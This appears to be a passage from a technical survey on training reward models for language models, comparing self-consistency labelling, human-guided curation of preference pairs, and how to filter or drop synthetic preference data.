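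### Learning from consistency

*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge on labels derived from the judge's own verdicts. The judge evaluates each pair eight times. The label depends on the average of these verdicts plus the average of the labels the pair received in earlier rounds. Suppose five of the eight verdicts favour response A, and all earlier labels favoured B. If A counts as +1 and B as −1, the sum is $0.25 - 1 = -0.75$, so the label stays B. Reinforcement learning then rewards verdicts that match the label, with a small bonus for written critiques that resemble the judge's other critiques of the pair.

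This raised Qwen3-8B's average on five benchmarks from 70.9% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning on human labels reached 72.5%. Without the memory of earlier labels, when only agreement with the model's current verdicts was rewarded, the average was 70.4%, slightly below the untrained model.

Liang and colleagues describe the method as free of human annotation, but they used human labels to choose the training pairs. They removed every pair on which all eight verdicts matched the human label, leaving the harder ones. A developer at a cold start couldn't do this. Checking for consistency also can't detect a stable false belief, because a judge that wrongly recommends the dryer every time is still consistent.

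### Human labels as a guide for models

The reward model at the top of the RewardBench 2 results comes from a project that combined people and models on a much larger scale. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million existing preference pairs from public datasets. In each of eight rounds, people carefully labelled some pairs, and the current reward model was tested on them. For each human-labelled pair, the team retrieved similar unverified pairs, where the number depended on the probability $p$ that the reward model gave to the right answer:

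$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Each mistake therefore added eight similar pairs, while a correct answer with 90% confidence added one. Several language models labelled the new pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. Unlike selection by uncertainty, this method also finds confident mistakes, if people have labelled at least one pair of that kind.

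After about a million pairs, the process ran without people. It kept 26 million pairs in all. In tests on an early version, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve the initial reward model. In a test of the first round, curation by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the language models human-labelled examples improved their curation by 0.9 points.

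How carefully people labelled also mattered. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. Giving them notes on what the user wanted as well raised it to 72.1, and adding search engines, code execution and other tools raised it to 74.2. A developer with a small budget may therefore gain more from checking each pair thoroughly than from labelling more pairs.

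### When to drop the generated pairs

The simplest test is to train the reward model with and without the generated pairs and compare the two versions on human-labelled responses from the current policy. If the generated pairs no longer help, the developer can drop them. Checking each kind of query separately is useful because generated pairs may still be the only data on subjects that people haven't labelled.

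Some kinds of generated pairs may be worth dropping early. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that pairs from a fixed larger and smaller model worked well only for DPO, which is a reason to be wary of using them to train a separate reward model. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* cites several studies in which reward models trained on pairs made by adding deliberate errors generalised poorly, because they learned to recognise the editing.

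The developer can filter the generated pairs with a reward model trained only on human labels, instead of dropping them all. Suppose 70% of the generated labels are right, the human-trained model is right on 90% of pairs, and the model's errors are independent of the errors in the labels. When the model agrees with a label, the label is right 95% of the time. When it disagrees, the label is wrong 79% of the time, so reversing the label is better than deleting the pair. But if the model is also right on only 70% of pairs, a label it disagrees with is equally likely to be right or wrong, and the developer should delete the pair.

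Liu and colleagues added discarded pairs with their labels reversed, which raised the average score of their best 8-billion-parameter reward model from 85.8 to 88.6. They could do this because their filter was already strong. A developer with a few hundred human labels can't assume their own filter is strong enough.

### How many human labels does a synthetic start save?

One could directly measure how many human labels the generated pairs replace by training reward models on increasing numbers of human labels, with and without the pairs, and comparing how many labels each model needs to reach the same accuracy. No published study appears to have done this for pairs labelled by construction.

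*RLTHF* (2025) comes closest, but it starts with labels from a judge. It adds human labels for a targeted 6 to 7% of the pairs, trains a reward model on the result and uses that model to relabel the whole dataset. DPO policies trained on the new labels had higher win rates than policies trained on the full set of human labels, and also beat policies trained on the judge's labels plus the same number of randomly chosen human ones. This suggests that targeting can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than 90%, although beating the full human set may partly reflect noise in the human labels.

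Other results are less favorable. ALMoST's 13,687 generated pairs matched 11,738 human labels, but the experiment used them in place of human labels and didn't test combining the two. West-of-N's generated pairs helped about as much as the second half of a human dataset, but the base model had already been trained on tens of thousands of labels. With 100 human pairs, LENS raised the score of the chosen responses from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 reached with 1,000 human pairs and no LENS.
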